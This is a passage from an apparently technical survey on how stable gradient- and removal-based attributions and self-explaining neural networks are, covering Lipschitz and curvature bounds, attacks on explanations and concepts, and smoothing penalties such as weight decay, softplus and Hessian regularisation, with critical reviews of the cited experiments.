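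They also trained neural networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower L. The networks classified wine quality, handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 images and ten classes of ImageNet. More weight decay made the attributions change less under random perturbations. Test accuracy stayed about the same on the first three datasets, but strong weight decay reduced it on the ImageNet classes.

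Smaller weights can also shrink the outputs and the scores, but Lin and colleagues found similar results when they compared attributions by correlation, which ignores scale. Their perturbations were random, so a deliberate search might have found larger changes.

Lin and colleagues note that weight decay helps gradient attributions too, because the size of the weights limits both L and the Hessian. In the one-layer softplus network above, halving every weight divides the bound on L by four and the bound on K by eight. This is one reason the two kinds of smoothness often improve together, although neither implies the other.

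### Astuteness

Instead of a global Lipschitz constant, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, use probabilities. A network is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant L, radius r and failure rate α if, for pairs of inputs drawn from the data,

P( |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − α.

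Explainer astuteness is the same kind of probability for explanations:

A(r, λ) = P( ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ λ·‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ).

If the astuteness A(1, 2) is 0.95, then 95% of input pairs at most 1 apart have explanations at most twice as far apart as the inputs. This describes typical data, so high astuteness does not protect against an attacker's altered image, which is not drawn from that data.

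For SHAP, the theorem is that if f is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant L and failure rate α, then astuteness for λ = 2√d·L is at least 1 − β, where β is at least α. For methods that remove one feature at a time, Khan and colleagues state the same result with β = α. For RISE, λ is √d·L, but they could prove the result only for α = 0.

The proofs have a gap when f is smooth only on the data. SHAP and occlusion run the network on inputs with features set to zero, and α may not reflect how smooth f is on those inputs. A network's output could vary smoothly across real chest X-rays but erratically across X-rays with black squares in them. Then α would be 0, but the occlusion scores could still jump. For SHAP, Khan and colleagues assume that the data distribution includes masked inputs, but they want such inputs to be rare, in which case erratic behaviour on them would hardly affect α.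 They say that removing single features requires no extra assumption, but that proof also compares outputs on masked inputs. The theorems hold if f is also Lipschitz on the masked inputs.

The tests compared measured astuteness with the predicted lower bound for seven datasets, four classifiers and three explanation methods. In all 84 combinations, the area under the measured curve exceeded the area under the predicted one, by 0.003 to 0.761. So the bound held on average but was often far below the measured value.

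Two choices weaken this evidence. The experiments set r to the median distance between training points, so about half of all pairs counted as close. For the neural networks, they also used a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, but the theorem covers the exact, removal-based definition.

Another experiment compared four-layer networks trained with a strong limit, a weak limit or no limit on each layer's Lipschitz constant. Astuteness reached 1 at smaller values of λ when the limit was stronger. Some of this difference may again come from smaller outputs, since λ is in the units of the scores.

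The bounds do not predict which method is most stable. RISE's theoretical constant is half of SHAP's, but RISE had the lowest astuteness of the three methods in a direct comparison. CXPlain, which trains a second model to predict the effect of removing each feature, had the highest.

LIME for tabular data is an exception to the rule that a smooth network is enough for stable attributions. It can optionally sort each feature's values into bins before fitting its linear model. Inputs in the same bins then receive the same explanation, but inputs on either side of a bin's edge can receive completely different ones, however close they are and however smooth the network is.

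### Bounds for gradient methods and the stable rank

Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and the Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, derived astuteness bounds for SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LIME that seem to require only a Lipschitz network. For SmoothGrad the constant is

λ = 2L / (smallest distance between two inputs).

The numerator limits the total change in a gradient, and dividing by the distance between inputs turns that limit into a rate. For the sine function's inputs at 0 and 0.0314, the formula gives 2/0.0314 ≈ 64, which is exactly the rate at which the plain gradient changes between them. If inputs can be arbitrarily close, λ is infinite. The constants for Integrated Gradients and LIME contain the same division. These results therefore don't remove the need for a bound on curvature.

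Simpson and colleagues also looked for a quantity that is easier to compute than L. They collect a layer's outputs for all the training points in a matrix X and define the stable rank of X as ‖X‖_F/‖X‖₂, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, divided by its spectral norm. (The usual definition squares this ratio.) The stable rank equals 1 if all the outputs lie along a single direction, and grows as they spread over more directions.

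To connect this to L, they use the fact that if a layer maps inputs far apart relative to their original distances, its Lipschitz constant must be large. Let D and Y hold the squared distances between pairs of points after and before the layer. Then

‖D‖_F² / ‖Y‖_F² ≤ L⁴,

and the stable rank of X appears when they expand ‖D‖_F². But the stable rank alone does not determine L. Multiplying a layer's outputs by 10 multiplies L by 10 and leaves the stable rank unchanged.

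They propose stable rank as a rough guide, with a high value suggesting less stable explanations. They measure stability with normalised astuteness. To compute it, they raise λ until every close pair satisfies the condition, rescale the λ axis so that this value becomes 1, and take the area under the curve. Higher scores are supposed to mean more stable explanations.

| Task | Network | Stable rank | Score for Integrated Gradients |
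|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | ReLU | 1.68 | 0.76 |
| XOR | tanh | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Iris, two features | 8 layers | 1.294 | 0.97 |
| Iris, two features | 16 layers | 1.297 | 0.89 |
| MNIST | 2 layers | 2.91 | 0.72 |
| MNIST | 4 layers | 2.52 | 0.68 |

The XOR result fits the proposal, but tanh is smooth and ReLU is not, which could explain the difference by itself. The two Iris networks have almost the same stable rank. The MNIST scores, from a separate comparison in the same paper, are the opposite of what the proposal predicts.

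The score is also unreliable. The area under the rescaled curve equals 1 − (average ratio / largest ratio), where each pair's ratio is its explanation change divided by its input change. If all 100 pairs in a dataset have a ratio of 1, the score is 0. If one pair's explanation becomes less stable and its ratio rises to 100, the score rises to 0.98.

### Multiplying the model's constant by the explainer's

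Sengupta and colleagues propose a simpler bound that should apply to any explanation method. They assume the model f has a local Lipschitz constant L_f, and the explanation E is a function of the model's output with Lipschitz constant L_E. For perturbations no larger than ε, the average change in the explanation is then at most L_E·L_f·ε. The proof is correct, since it only multiplies the two constants, as is standard for a composition of Lipschitz functions.

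The assumption that the explanation E is a function of the network's output fails for gradients. If it held, two inputs with the same output would have the same explanation. But sin(x) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = π, and its gradients there are 1 and −1. No function of the output can return both, so the Lipschitz constant L_E does not exist.

As with the sine function, a network's output generally does not determine its gradient. If it did, the gradient would be the same everywhere on a surface of equal output, and because the gradient is perpendicular to that surface, the surface would have to be flat. Linear models and single units g(w·x) meet this condition, but networks with curved surfaces do not. The attack by Dombrowski and colleagues moves the input along such a curved surface. Using all of a classifier's outputs instead of one rarely helps, because ten logits cannot generally determine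 the gradient at an image with 784 pixels.

Removal-based attributions are not functions of the output at x either. For f = x₁ + x₂ with a baseline of zero, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give an output of 1, but their attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). However, these attributions depend only on the list of outputs for all subsets of features. If E takes that list as its input, the multiplication is valid and gives the bound of Lin and colleagues. For a gradient attribution, E would have to take the gradient as its input, and the constant for that step is K.

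Sengupta and colleagues also prove that if a model's output jumps at x, any locally faithful explanation must jump there too. They call an explanation locally faithful if it always changes by at least some fixed fraction c of the change in the output. A linear model's gradient describes the model exactly, but it isn't locally faithful by this definition because it stays constant while the output changes.

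SHAP scores add up to the output minus a constant, so if the output changes by Δ, the d scores must change by Δ in total, and the vector of scores must move by at least Δ/√d. The same is true of Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline. If the network's Lipschitz constant is L, the Lipschitz constant of SHAP with baseline removal therefore lies between L/√d and 2√d·L. Up to these factors, a small L is both necessary and sufficient for stable SHAP values.

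### Do robust predictions and stable explanations go together?

Several earlier papers had concluded that training a network to resist attacks on its predictions also makes its explanations harder to manipulate, and vice versa. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, tested this with Dombrowski and colleagues' attack, which pushes one image's attribution towards another's. They chose 150 varied test images from each dataset, attacked all 22,350 ordered pairs, and measured the distance to the target attribution before and after the attack, counting a larger distance afterwards as better.

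At first, the two properties rose together. The CIFAR-10 experiments used TRADES, a training method that penalises changes in the predictions under attack. As the weight of this penalty rose from 0 to 10, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 34.9%, and the distance after the attack rose from 6.2 to 11.6 (in units of 10⁻⁷). But the distance before the attack also rose, from 10.4 to 18.6, so the attack still closed about 40% of the distance at both weights.

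They then added a second term, λ·‖φ(x + ζ) − φ(x)‖, to ordinary adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Here ζ is random noise. A positive λ penalises attributions that change under noise, and a negative λ rewards them. The CIFAR-10 results for gradient times input were as follows.

| Network | λ | Distance before | Distance after | Share remaining | Accuracy under attack |
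|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 0 | 16.9 | 6.9 | 41% | 35.1% |
| ConvNet | 50,000 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 36% | 35.3% |
| ConvNet | −3,000 | 19.0 | 7.6 | 40% | 34.9% |
| ResNet18 | 0 | 32.0 | 21.9 | 68% | 29.1% |
| ResNet18 | 50,000 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 67% | 29.7% |
| ResNet18 | −3,000 | 70.2 | 36.3 | 52% | 29.3% |

For each network, accuracy under attack hardly changed, but the distance after the attack varied by a factor of more than four. Chen and colleagues concluded that robust predictions and stable explanations may not be strongly correlated.

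Chen and colleagues also concluded that penalising changes in the attributions makes explanations less robust, but the way they measured robustness is a likelier explanation for their results. With a positive λ, the network spread its scores over more pixels, and with a negative λ over fewer. Two spread-out attributions tend to be closer together than two concentrated ones, so the attack starts nearer its target. They attribute the differences after the attack mainly to these initial distances. Measured by the share of the initial distance that remains after the attack, ResNet18 does better with the positive λ than with the negative one, and the three ConvNets have similar results. The negative λ also reduced ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary images from 67% to 39%.

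The noise ζ has a standard deviation of 1. If the pixels were normalised in the usual way, the noise is about as large as the variation in the images, so we can learn little from the added term about small changes to the input. The experiments show that adversarial accuracy does not determine how far apart a network's attributions are, but they don't measure how fast those attributions change near an image.

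## Networks trained to explain themselves with slowly changing coefficients

A self-explaining neural network computes a list of coefficients that it uses to make its prediction and that also serve as the explanation. Training can therefore act on the explanation directly, whereas the methods discussed so far compute an attribution for a network that is already trained. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed self-explaining networks in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, along with a penalty meant to make the coefficients change slowly.

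### From a linear model to a self-explaining network

These networks extend the linear model f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d. Each coefficient in the linear model is how much the output rises when that feature rises by one, and it is the same for every input. Letting the coefficients depend on the input allows the model to fit more complicated data. The model becomes f(x) = θ(x)·x, where θ is itself a neural network. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) points out that this is related to varying-coefficient models in statistics.

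Writing a function in this form does not by itself explain it. We can write almost any function f this way by setting θ₁(x) = f(x)/x₁ and all the other coefficients to zero, which credits the first feature with the entire output. The coefficients are informative only if, near each input, they behave like those of a linear model.

The next step replaces raw features with concepts. Single pixels mean little to people, so a second network h turns the image into a short list of k numbers, each saying how strongly some concept is present. The model becomes

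f(x) = θ(x)·h(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x).

A classifier has a separate set of coefficients for each class. Experts can define the concepts, or the network can learn them with an autoencoder, which is trained to compress the input into k numbers and reconstruct the input from them. Another term in the loss favours describing each input with few concepts. To find out what a learned concept means, users look at the training examples that activate it most. In one model of handwritten digits, one concept responded mainly to diagonal strokes, as in a 7, and another to stylised 2s. For tabular data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the features themselves as concepts, h(x) = x.

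### Measuring change in concepts instead of inputs

The coefficients θ are difference-bounded by h if there is a number L such that

‖θ(x) − θ(y)‖ ≤ L·‖h(x) − h(y)‖ for all inputs x and y.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require only a local version, in which L and the size of the neighbourhood may depend on the input. When h(x) = x, this version is easy to meet for the same reason that the local Lipschitz condition is.

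With h(x) = x, the inequality is ordinary Lipschitz continuity. With learned concepts, it allows the coefficients to change a lot when a tiny change to the image changes the concepts a lot. It limits how fast θ changes with the image only if h has a finite Lipschitz constant M, in which case the Lipschitz constant of θ is at most L·M.

It is also stricter in that two inputs with the same concepts must have the same coefficients. A 784-pixel digit image can change in at least 779 independent directions with almost no effect on five concepts. The θ network takes the whole image as input, and nothing in its design keeps the coefficients fixed along those directions. Computing θ from h(x) instead of x would enforce the requirement.

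### The penalty

Since the condition is hard to impose directly, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola derive a substitute by supposing that θ is constant near x. The output then depends on x only through the concepts, and its derivative with respect to the concepts is θ. By the chain rule, ∇f(x) = J_h(x)ᵀθ, where J_h is the Jacobian of h, the matrix of derivatives of each concept with respect to each feature. The penalty is the amount by which this equation fails:

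P(x) = ‖∇f(x) − J_h(x)ᵀθ(x)‖.

Training minimises the classification loss plus λ·P, along with the loss for learning concepts. A larger λ puts more weight on the penalty.

In fact θ is not constant, so the product rule gives the gradient a second term:

∇f(x) = J_h(x)ᵀθ(x) + J_θ(x)ᵀh(x).

Subtracting the first term leaves P(x) = ‖J_θ(x)ᵀh(x)‖. The Jacobian J_θ describes how fast the coefficients change, but the penalty limits only its product with h. If the input moves by a small δ, the coefficients change by J_θδ, which changes the output by h·(J_θδ). The penalty limits this change in the output, but it allows the coefficients to change arbitrarily fast as long as the effects of those changes on the output cancel.

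### Does the penalty enforce the condition?

Take h(x) = x and f(x) = ‖x‖, the length of x, with θ(x) = x/‖x‖. Then θ(x)·x equals ‖x‖, as required, and the gradient of f is also x/‖x‖, so the penalty is zero everywhere except at the origin, where it is undefined. But the coefficients change at a rate of up to 1/‖x‖. The inputs (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are 0.0014 apart, while their coefficients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are 1.4 apart, which is 1,000 times as far. This ratio grows without limit closer to the origin, so no single L works for all inputs, and at the origin even the local condition fails. In standardised data, the origin is the average input, so real inputs may well lie near it.

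Doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, and the output equals ∇f(x)·x. If we set the coefficients θ to the gradient, the network becomes a self-explaining model whose penalty is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where the coefficients jump. Its explanation is then the raw gradient, which self-explaining models were supposed to improve on.

A θ network with ordinary activations is continuous, so its coefficients can't jump, but they can change very steeply. Suppose they go from (0, 0) to (1, −1) as x₁ − x₂ rises from 0 to a small width w. The penalty is zero outside this band and at most 1.4 inside it, so its average over evenly spread data is proportional to w. The coefficients change at a rate of 2/w. Making the band ten times narrower therefore cuts the average penalty to a tenth but makes the coefficients change ten times faster, so in this case the penalty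 favors less stable coefficients.

Duplicated features cause a similar problem. If x₁ = x₂ throughout the data, the coefficients s(x) on x₁ and −s(x) on x₂ cancel in the output, and the penalty is zero on the data no matter how fast s varies.

The penalty can also be large when the coefficients change slowly. With one feature and f(x) = x², θ(x) must be x, which changes at a constant rate of 1. The gradient is 2x, so the penalty is |x|, which is 100 at x = 100. Because the penalty grows while the coefficient's rate of change stays the same, this example contradicts the claim by Subhash and colleagues that higher values mean less stable coefficients. The length function is not linear but has zero penalty, so it is a counterexample to their classification of the penalty as a measure of how far a model is from linear.

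A small penalty P guarantees that the coefficients are locally faithful to the model, but not that they are stable. If P is at most ε, the coefficients predict the model's response to small input changes with an error of at most ε per unit of distance moved. When h(x) = x, θ is therefore within ε of the gradient, and the change in θ between two inputs differs from the change in the gradient by at most 2ε. The explanation is then about as stable as a gradient attribution and depends on the network's curvature in the same way.

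If h(x) = x and the penalty is zero everywhere, the coefficients θ equal the gradient and are constant along every straight line out from the origin. If θ is also continuous at the origin, where these lines meet, the coefficients are the same everywhere and the model is linear. But training applies the penalty only at the training inputs, so the coefficients can still change sharply in regions with little data.

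*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) is a follow-up that deals with the kinks directly. Inside one linear piece of a ReLU network, the input z_j to each hidden unit is a linear function of x, and the distance to that unit's kink is |z_j|/‖∇z_j‖. The smallest such distance over all hidden units is the radius of a ball around x in which the gradient provably stays the same. Lee and colleagues train networks to enlarge this radius, using a relaxed version of the formula because the exact one is hard to optimise. They applied the method to colour photographs of 299 by 299 pixels by computing the gradients of only a random subset of directions at each step. Their certificate has a definite radius, unlike the local condition, but it doesn't limit how much the gradient changes outside the ball.

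### Accuracy and stability in the original experiments

On the MNIST handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at the strongest setting, λ = 1, an increase from 89 to 130 errors on the 10,000 test digits. The self-explaining network reached 82.02% on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. On CIFAR-10, the self-explaining network reached 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider normal for a network of that size.

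They then varied λ on COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, and plotted accuracy alongside the estimated rate at which the coefficients change. The curves show a trade-off between stability and accuracy, although the penalty often improved accuracy, probably because it also reduced overfitting. In one COMPAS example, two people differed only in whether the data recorded them as African American, and the network trained with the penalty gave them more similar explanations. So the penalty helped in practice, even though it doesn't enforce the condition. It may have worked partly by making the networks closer to linear, since it ties the coefficients to the gradient.

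In a comparison across several datasets, the self-explaining networks were consistently and substantially more stable than LIME, SHAP and the other methods tested. The search for worst cases should have made the self-explaining networks look worse, because it was stronger for them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could follow gradients to the least stable neighbour for these networks, but again relied on a small number of trials without gradients for the other methods.

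A bigger problem is that the comparison with SHAP uses different quantities. For a linear model, the coefficients θ never change, so their measured instability is zero. SHAP scores each feature of the same model as its weight wᵢ times the feature's distance from its average, so the score changes whenever the feature does. A self-explaining network can therefore score better than SHAP merely because it reports coefficients instead of contributions. It would have been fairer to compare SHAP with the network's contributions, θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x).

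With learned concepts, the denominators differ as well. The self-explaining network's score divides by the change in the concepts, while the other scores divide by the change in the pixels. If we multiply all the concepts by 10 and divide all the coefficients by 10, the predictions stay the same but the network's measured instability falls by a factor of 100.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested faithfulness by setting one coefficient at a time to zero and comparing the drop in the predicted probability with the concept's score. When the concepts are the input features themselves, h(x) = x, this doesn't remove a feature completely, because the network that computes the other coefficients still receives it. The feature can therefore influence the prediction through coefficients that the explanation assigns to other features.

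Four graduate students later rebuilt the model from scratch, partly because the public code appeared to contain a major bug. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, they report accuracies on MNIST and COMPAS similar to those in the original paper, but their accuracy fell considerably more as λ increased. They also had trouble finding examples whose explanations made sense. When they replaced the autoencoder with one designed to separate independent factors, such as a digit's width and angle, the concepts became easier to interpret but still overlapped.

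### Attacks on the concepts

The condition limits changes in θ relative to changes in h, but does not limit h itself. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this to attack a self-explaining network that had learned 12 concepts from MNIST. They changed each pixel by at most 0.3, searching for an image that kept its class while its concepts moved towards those of a different digit. In one case, the network still classified a 9 as a 9 and the coefficients hardly changed, but the concepts became close to those of a 2.

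The attack also worked across the test set. An altered digit's concepts were typically closer to those of some digit from another class than an unaltered digit's concepts were to those of its nearest neighbour in the same class. A change of 0.3 is large if pixels run from 0 to 1, but the altered digits still looked like the originals to a person.

The second target was PrototypeDL, a network that compares the input with 15 learned prototype images and uses the distances as its concepts. Its coefficients are constant, so their Lipschitz constant is zero and the model satisfies the stability condition. Before the attack, the prototype nearest to one image of a 2 was also a 2, at a distance of 0.23. Afterwards the nearest was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, but the network still classified the image as a 2.

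The stability measure can't detect such attacks, because it divides by the change in the concepts. The further an attack moves the concepts without affecting θ, the more stable the explanation appears. Zheng and colleagues suggest adding a local Lipschitz condition on h, or training h on attacked images.

Other models that use concepts have the same weakness. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) describes attacks on concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of concepts and then predict the class from them. The attacks introduce irrelevant concepts without changing the class, and the paper again proposes training on attacked images as a defence. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) found that a concept bottleneck model's predictions were more robust than a standard classifier's to attacks on the latent code used to generate the images, but less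 robust to attacks on the concepts.

In *SENNs and Adversarial Robustness*, Pepe, D'Antonio and Dimitrov (2025) attacked the predictions of a self-explaining network on 1,000 digits. When each pixel could change by about half its range, some attacks pushed accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. An attack of that strength can turn an image almost uniformly grey, so the result provides little evidence about small changes and no evidence about the stability of explanations.

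*C-SENN* (2022) tries to improve the concepts with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related images similar representations and unrelated images different ones. It keeps the original penalty and says this makes θ robust to small changes in the concepts, but the penalty does not guarantee that robustness.

### Survival analysis, time series and reinforcement learning

Most later applications avoid the problem of unstable concepts by using the input features directly. *CoxSE* (Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues, 2024) applies the design to survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as a patient's death. The standard Cox model gives each patient a log-risk of w·x, and CoxSE lets the weights w depend on x. On 458,117 cancer records, CoxSE ranked 84.37% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order, compared with 84.35% for an ordinary neural network and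 80.05% for the linear Cox model.

CoxSE also shows when the penalty conflicts with accuracy. On synthetic data, cross-validation selected a penalty weight of 0.5 when the log-risk was linear, but 0.000003 when it was a weighted sum of squares. The small weight is expected because, for a sum of squares, ∇f(x)·x is twice f(x), so no coefficients can both equal the gradient and produce the right output.

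Alabdallah and colleagues measured stability by the angle between explanations, because multiplying the log-risk by a positive constant doesn't change the order of the patients. Using the angle also removes the scale problem. CoxSE's explanations were more stable than SHAP's explanations of the ordinary network, and they attribute this to the penalty. However, the penalty's weight on the cancer data was only 0.00001, so some of the difference may again come from comparing coefficients with contributions.

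For time series, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, replaced the penalty with one that measures the change in the coefficients directly. Their model predicts the next value of each variable from past values of all of them, and the coefficients indicate which variables influence which. The new penalty is the average of ‖Ψₜ₊₁ − Ψₜ‖², where Ψₜ contains all the coefficients at time t, so it also penalizes changes that cancel in the output. If the penalty is zero, the model is linear on the training data. But it covers only the observed sequence of inputs and doesn't divide by the change in the inputs, so it isn't a Lipschitz bound either.

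In a simulation of ten predator and ten prey species, the model detected positive effects with a balanced accuracy of 0.93 and negative effects with 0.999, compared with 0.89 and 0.85 for the best competing neural network. On simulated brain scans, another method recovered the network of influences better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.73 compared with the model's 0.65. A moderate smoothing penalty improved the model's results on the brain scans and on a simulated weather-like system. These tests measure whether the model finds the right influences, so they are only indirect evidence about stability.

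In *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025) trained a self-explaining network to decide which base stations a phone should connect to. In a simulator with three phones and three base stations, it earned an average return of 1.805, compared with 1.803 for an ordinary network and 1.428 for the best existing rule of thumb. They name sensitivity to λ as the main limitation.

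Their evidence on stability is hard to interpret. They report that returns fell as λ and the estimated Lipschitz constant increased, although a stronger penalty was supposed to lower that constant. Their formula for the constant also uses the model's output where the original formula uses the coefficients. If their code follows the formula, they measured how fast the policy's output changes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty made the explanations more stable.

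## Making the network smoother through activations, penalties and bounded layers

Another option is to train an ordinary network to be smoother, without comparing the explanations of different inputs. For gradient attributions, this means lowering the network's curvature. For removal-based attributions, it means lowering the network's Lipschitz constant, which some designs do by limiting how much each layer can amplify changes in its input.

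### Softplus, weight decay and a Hessian penalty

The largest norm of the Hessian limits how fast a gradient attribution can change. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) tests three ways to lower this norm. It uses the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm.

Weight decay makes a fully connected network smoother because the norm of the network's Hessian is bounded by a sum of products of weight norms. In a six-layer network, each product contains between 7 and 12 factors, so halving every weight divides the bound by at least 128. Softplus helps because its largest second derivative, β/4, multiplies the whole bound, so a smaller β lowers the bound. The Hessian penalty adds the squared norm of the Hessian at each training image to the loss, multiplied by a coefficient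 ζ. It penalizes the Hessian itself instead of a bound, but only at the training images.

A small β doesn't by itself guarantee a smooth network. Softplus with β = 10 gives the same result as multiplying the input by 10, applying softplus with β = 1 and dividing by 10. A network with β = 1 can therefore compute the same function as one with β = 10 if we multiply the first layer's weights and all but the last layer's biases by 10, and divide the last layer's weights by 10. Weight decay penalizes such large weights. Dombrowski and colleagues found that training didn't compensate in this way, and the weights stayed about the same size for different values of β.

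For ReLU networks the Hessian bound is infinite, but they also proved a bound on how much the gradient can change at each kink. This bound again depends on the product of the weight norms, so weight decay helps ReLU networks too, although the result doesn't limit how many kinks a small change in the input can cross.

They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of settings. To measure stability, they added Gaussian noise to the 10,000 test images and calculated the correlation between each image's gradient heatmaps before and after the noise was added. The results below are for noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range, or about 6 on a scale of 0 to 255.

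| Weight decay | Activation | Hessian weight ζ | Test accuracy | Correlation | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ReLU | 0 | 85.8% | 0.32 | – |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | 0 | 88.6% | 0.45 | – |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 88.8% | 0.49 | 91.7 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0.000001 | 88.2% | 0.73 | 17.7 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0001 | 86.5% | 0.88 | 3.1 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0.01 | 82.7% | 0.90 | 0.4 |

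With ζ = 0.000001, the three measures together raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.73 and improved accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The Hessian penalty contributed more than half of the gain in stability, and softplus very little at this β. A penalty ten times weaker, which they used for their example heatmaps, gave an accuracy of 89.0%, the highest of all their networks, and a Hessian norm of 35.5. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy, which fell to 84.8% at ζ = 0.001, below that of the network with no smoothing. Too much of the other two measures also lowered accuracy, to 81.4% for the ReLU network with weight decay of 0.01 and to 86.8% for the softplus network when β was lowered from 10 to 1.

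Other attribution methods also became more stable. The correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.76 for gradient times input, from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients, and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

The paper calls the altered images adversarial, but the noise was random, so the experiments don't show how well these networks resist a deliberate attack. Softplus and the Hessian penalty also helped less against salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few pixels black or white. This is probably because the Hessian describes only small changes to the input, and these pixels change a lot.

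A low Hessian norm isn't enough to predict stability. With β = 10, a network with weight decay of 0.005 and no Hessian penalty had a norm of 9.5 and a correlation of 0.64. Another with no weight decay and a Hessian penalty of ζ = 0.00001 had a similar norm, 8.5, but a correlation of 0.84. Strong weight decay probably shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian, so the gradient still changes a lot relative to its length.

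### Measuring curvature with two gradients

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the Hessian of a single logit has 9.4 million entries. Training methods avoid computing all of them by working with the product Hv, which describes how the gradient changes as the input moves in a direction v. Two gradients are enough to estimate it:

Hv ≈ (∇S(x + tv) − ∇S(x)) / t, for a small step t.

The function S = x₁²x₂ has gradient (2x₁x₂, x₁²), which is (2, 1) at the point (1, 1) and (2.02, 1.0201) at (1.01, 1). Dividing the difference between these gradients by 0.01 gives (2, 2.01), while the exact Hessian-vector product at (1, 1) for v = (1, 0) is (2, 2).

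The choice of v determines which norm of H we can estimate from Hv. If the entries of v are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the average of ‖Hv‖² is the squared Frobenius norm. Dombrowski and colleagues used one random v per image and found a typical error of only 6%. To find the spectral norm instead, we can start with a random v and repeatedly replace it with Hv scaled to length 1. The vector turns towards the direction in which the gradient changes fastest, and the length of Hv approaches the spectral norm.

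To make predictions robust, Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, look for the same direction with ten steps of gradient ascent on ‖Hv‖ and penalise the result. Suppose the winning logit is ahead by 2 and the gradient of this lead has length 1. If the curvature is zero, an attacker must move the input at least 2 to change the class. If the curvature can be as high as 2, their bound guarantees only a distance of 1, because the gradient can grow along the way. On handwritten digits and small images of clothing, the penalty made predictions more robust than a penalty on the gradient alone did, but Mustafa et al. didn't test its effect on explanations.

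Both papers calculate Hv exactly by differentiating v·∇S, so they don't need to choose a step size. For a ReLU network, though, the exact Hv is zero inside every linear piece, while the difference between two gradients picks up any kink between the two points. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier training method, CURE, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, that estimates curvature from such gradient differences.

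### Smooth surface regularisation

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, penalise the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which in their method equals its spectral norm. Their method, smooth surface regularisation, is designed for ReLU networks. It uses a formula from Singla and colleagues for the Hessian of the training loss:

H̃ = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ.

The columns of W are the gradients of the logits, p is the list of class probabilities, and diag(p) is a matrix with p on its diagonal. The largest eigenvalue is quick to compute because it is also the largest eigenvalue of a much smaller matrix, with one row and column per class (10 by 10 for CIFAR-10).

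The formula is exact inside each linear piece of the network, but it leaves out the kinks between pieces, where the gradients of the logits jump. It therefore captures only the curvature from the softmax and the loss. With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p)·‖w₁ − w₂‖², where p is now the probability of one class and w₁ and w₂ are the gradients of the two logits. Training can reduce this eigenvalue by making the network more confident. For example, doubling both logits when they differ by 5 reduces the eigenvalue to about 1/37 of its previous value, but it also doubles every jump in the logits' gradients.

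The penalty nevertheless made attributions more stable under attack. Wang and colleagues attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images, with limits on the change per pixel from 2 to 16 out of 255. They measured the cosine distance between the attributions before and after the attack, which is 0 when both point in the same direction. For gradient times input, the penalty reduced the average distance from 0.23 to 0.15 under the attack on the highest-scored pixels, and from 0.24 to 0.14 under the attack designed to produce a target heatmap. With adversarial training, the distances were 0.18 and 0.16. The penalty may have worked by making the logits' gradients more similar or shorter, which can also shrink the jumps at kinks.

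An epoch took about 11 minutes with the penalty and 14 with adversarial training. The reported accuracies, 81.2% and 82.9%, are for the training images, so they don't show how the penalty affects accuracy on new images.

Smoothing the gradient may also protect other attribution methods. On an ImageNet network with standard training, perturbations designed only to change the gradient attribution altered Integrated Gradients about as much as direct attacks on it did.

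### Low-curvature networks

Srinivas and colleagues address the scale problem by dividing the norm of the Hessian by the length of the gradient. This normalised curvature is

C(x) = ‖H(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε),

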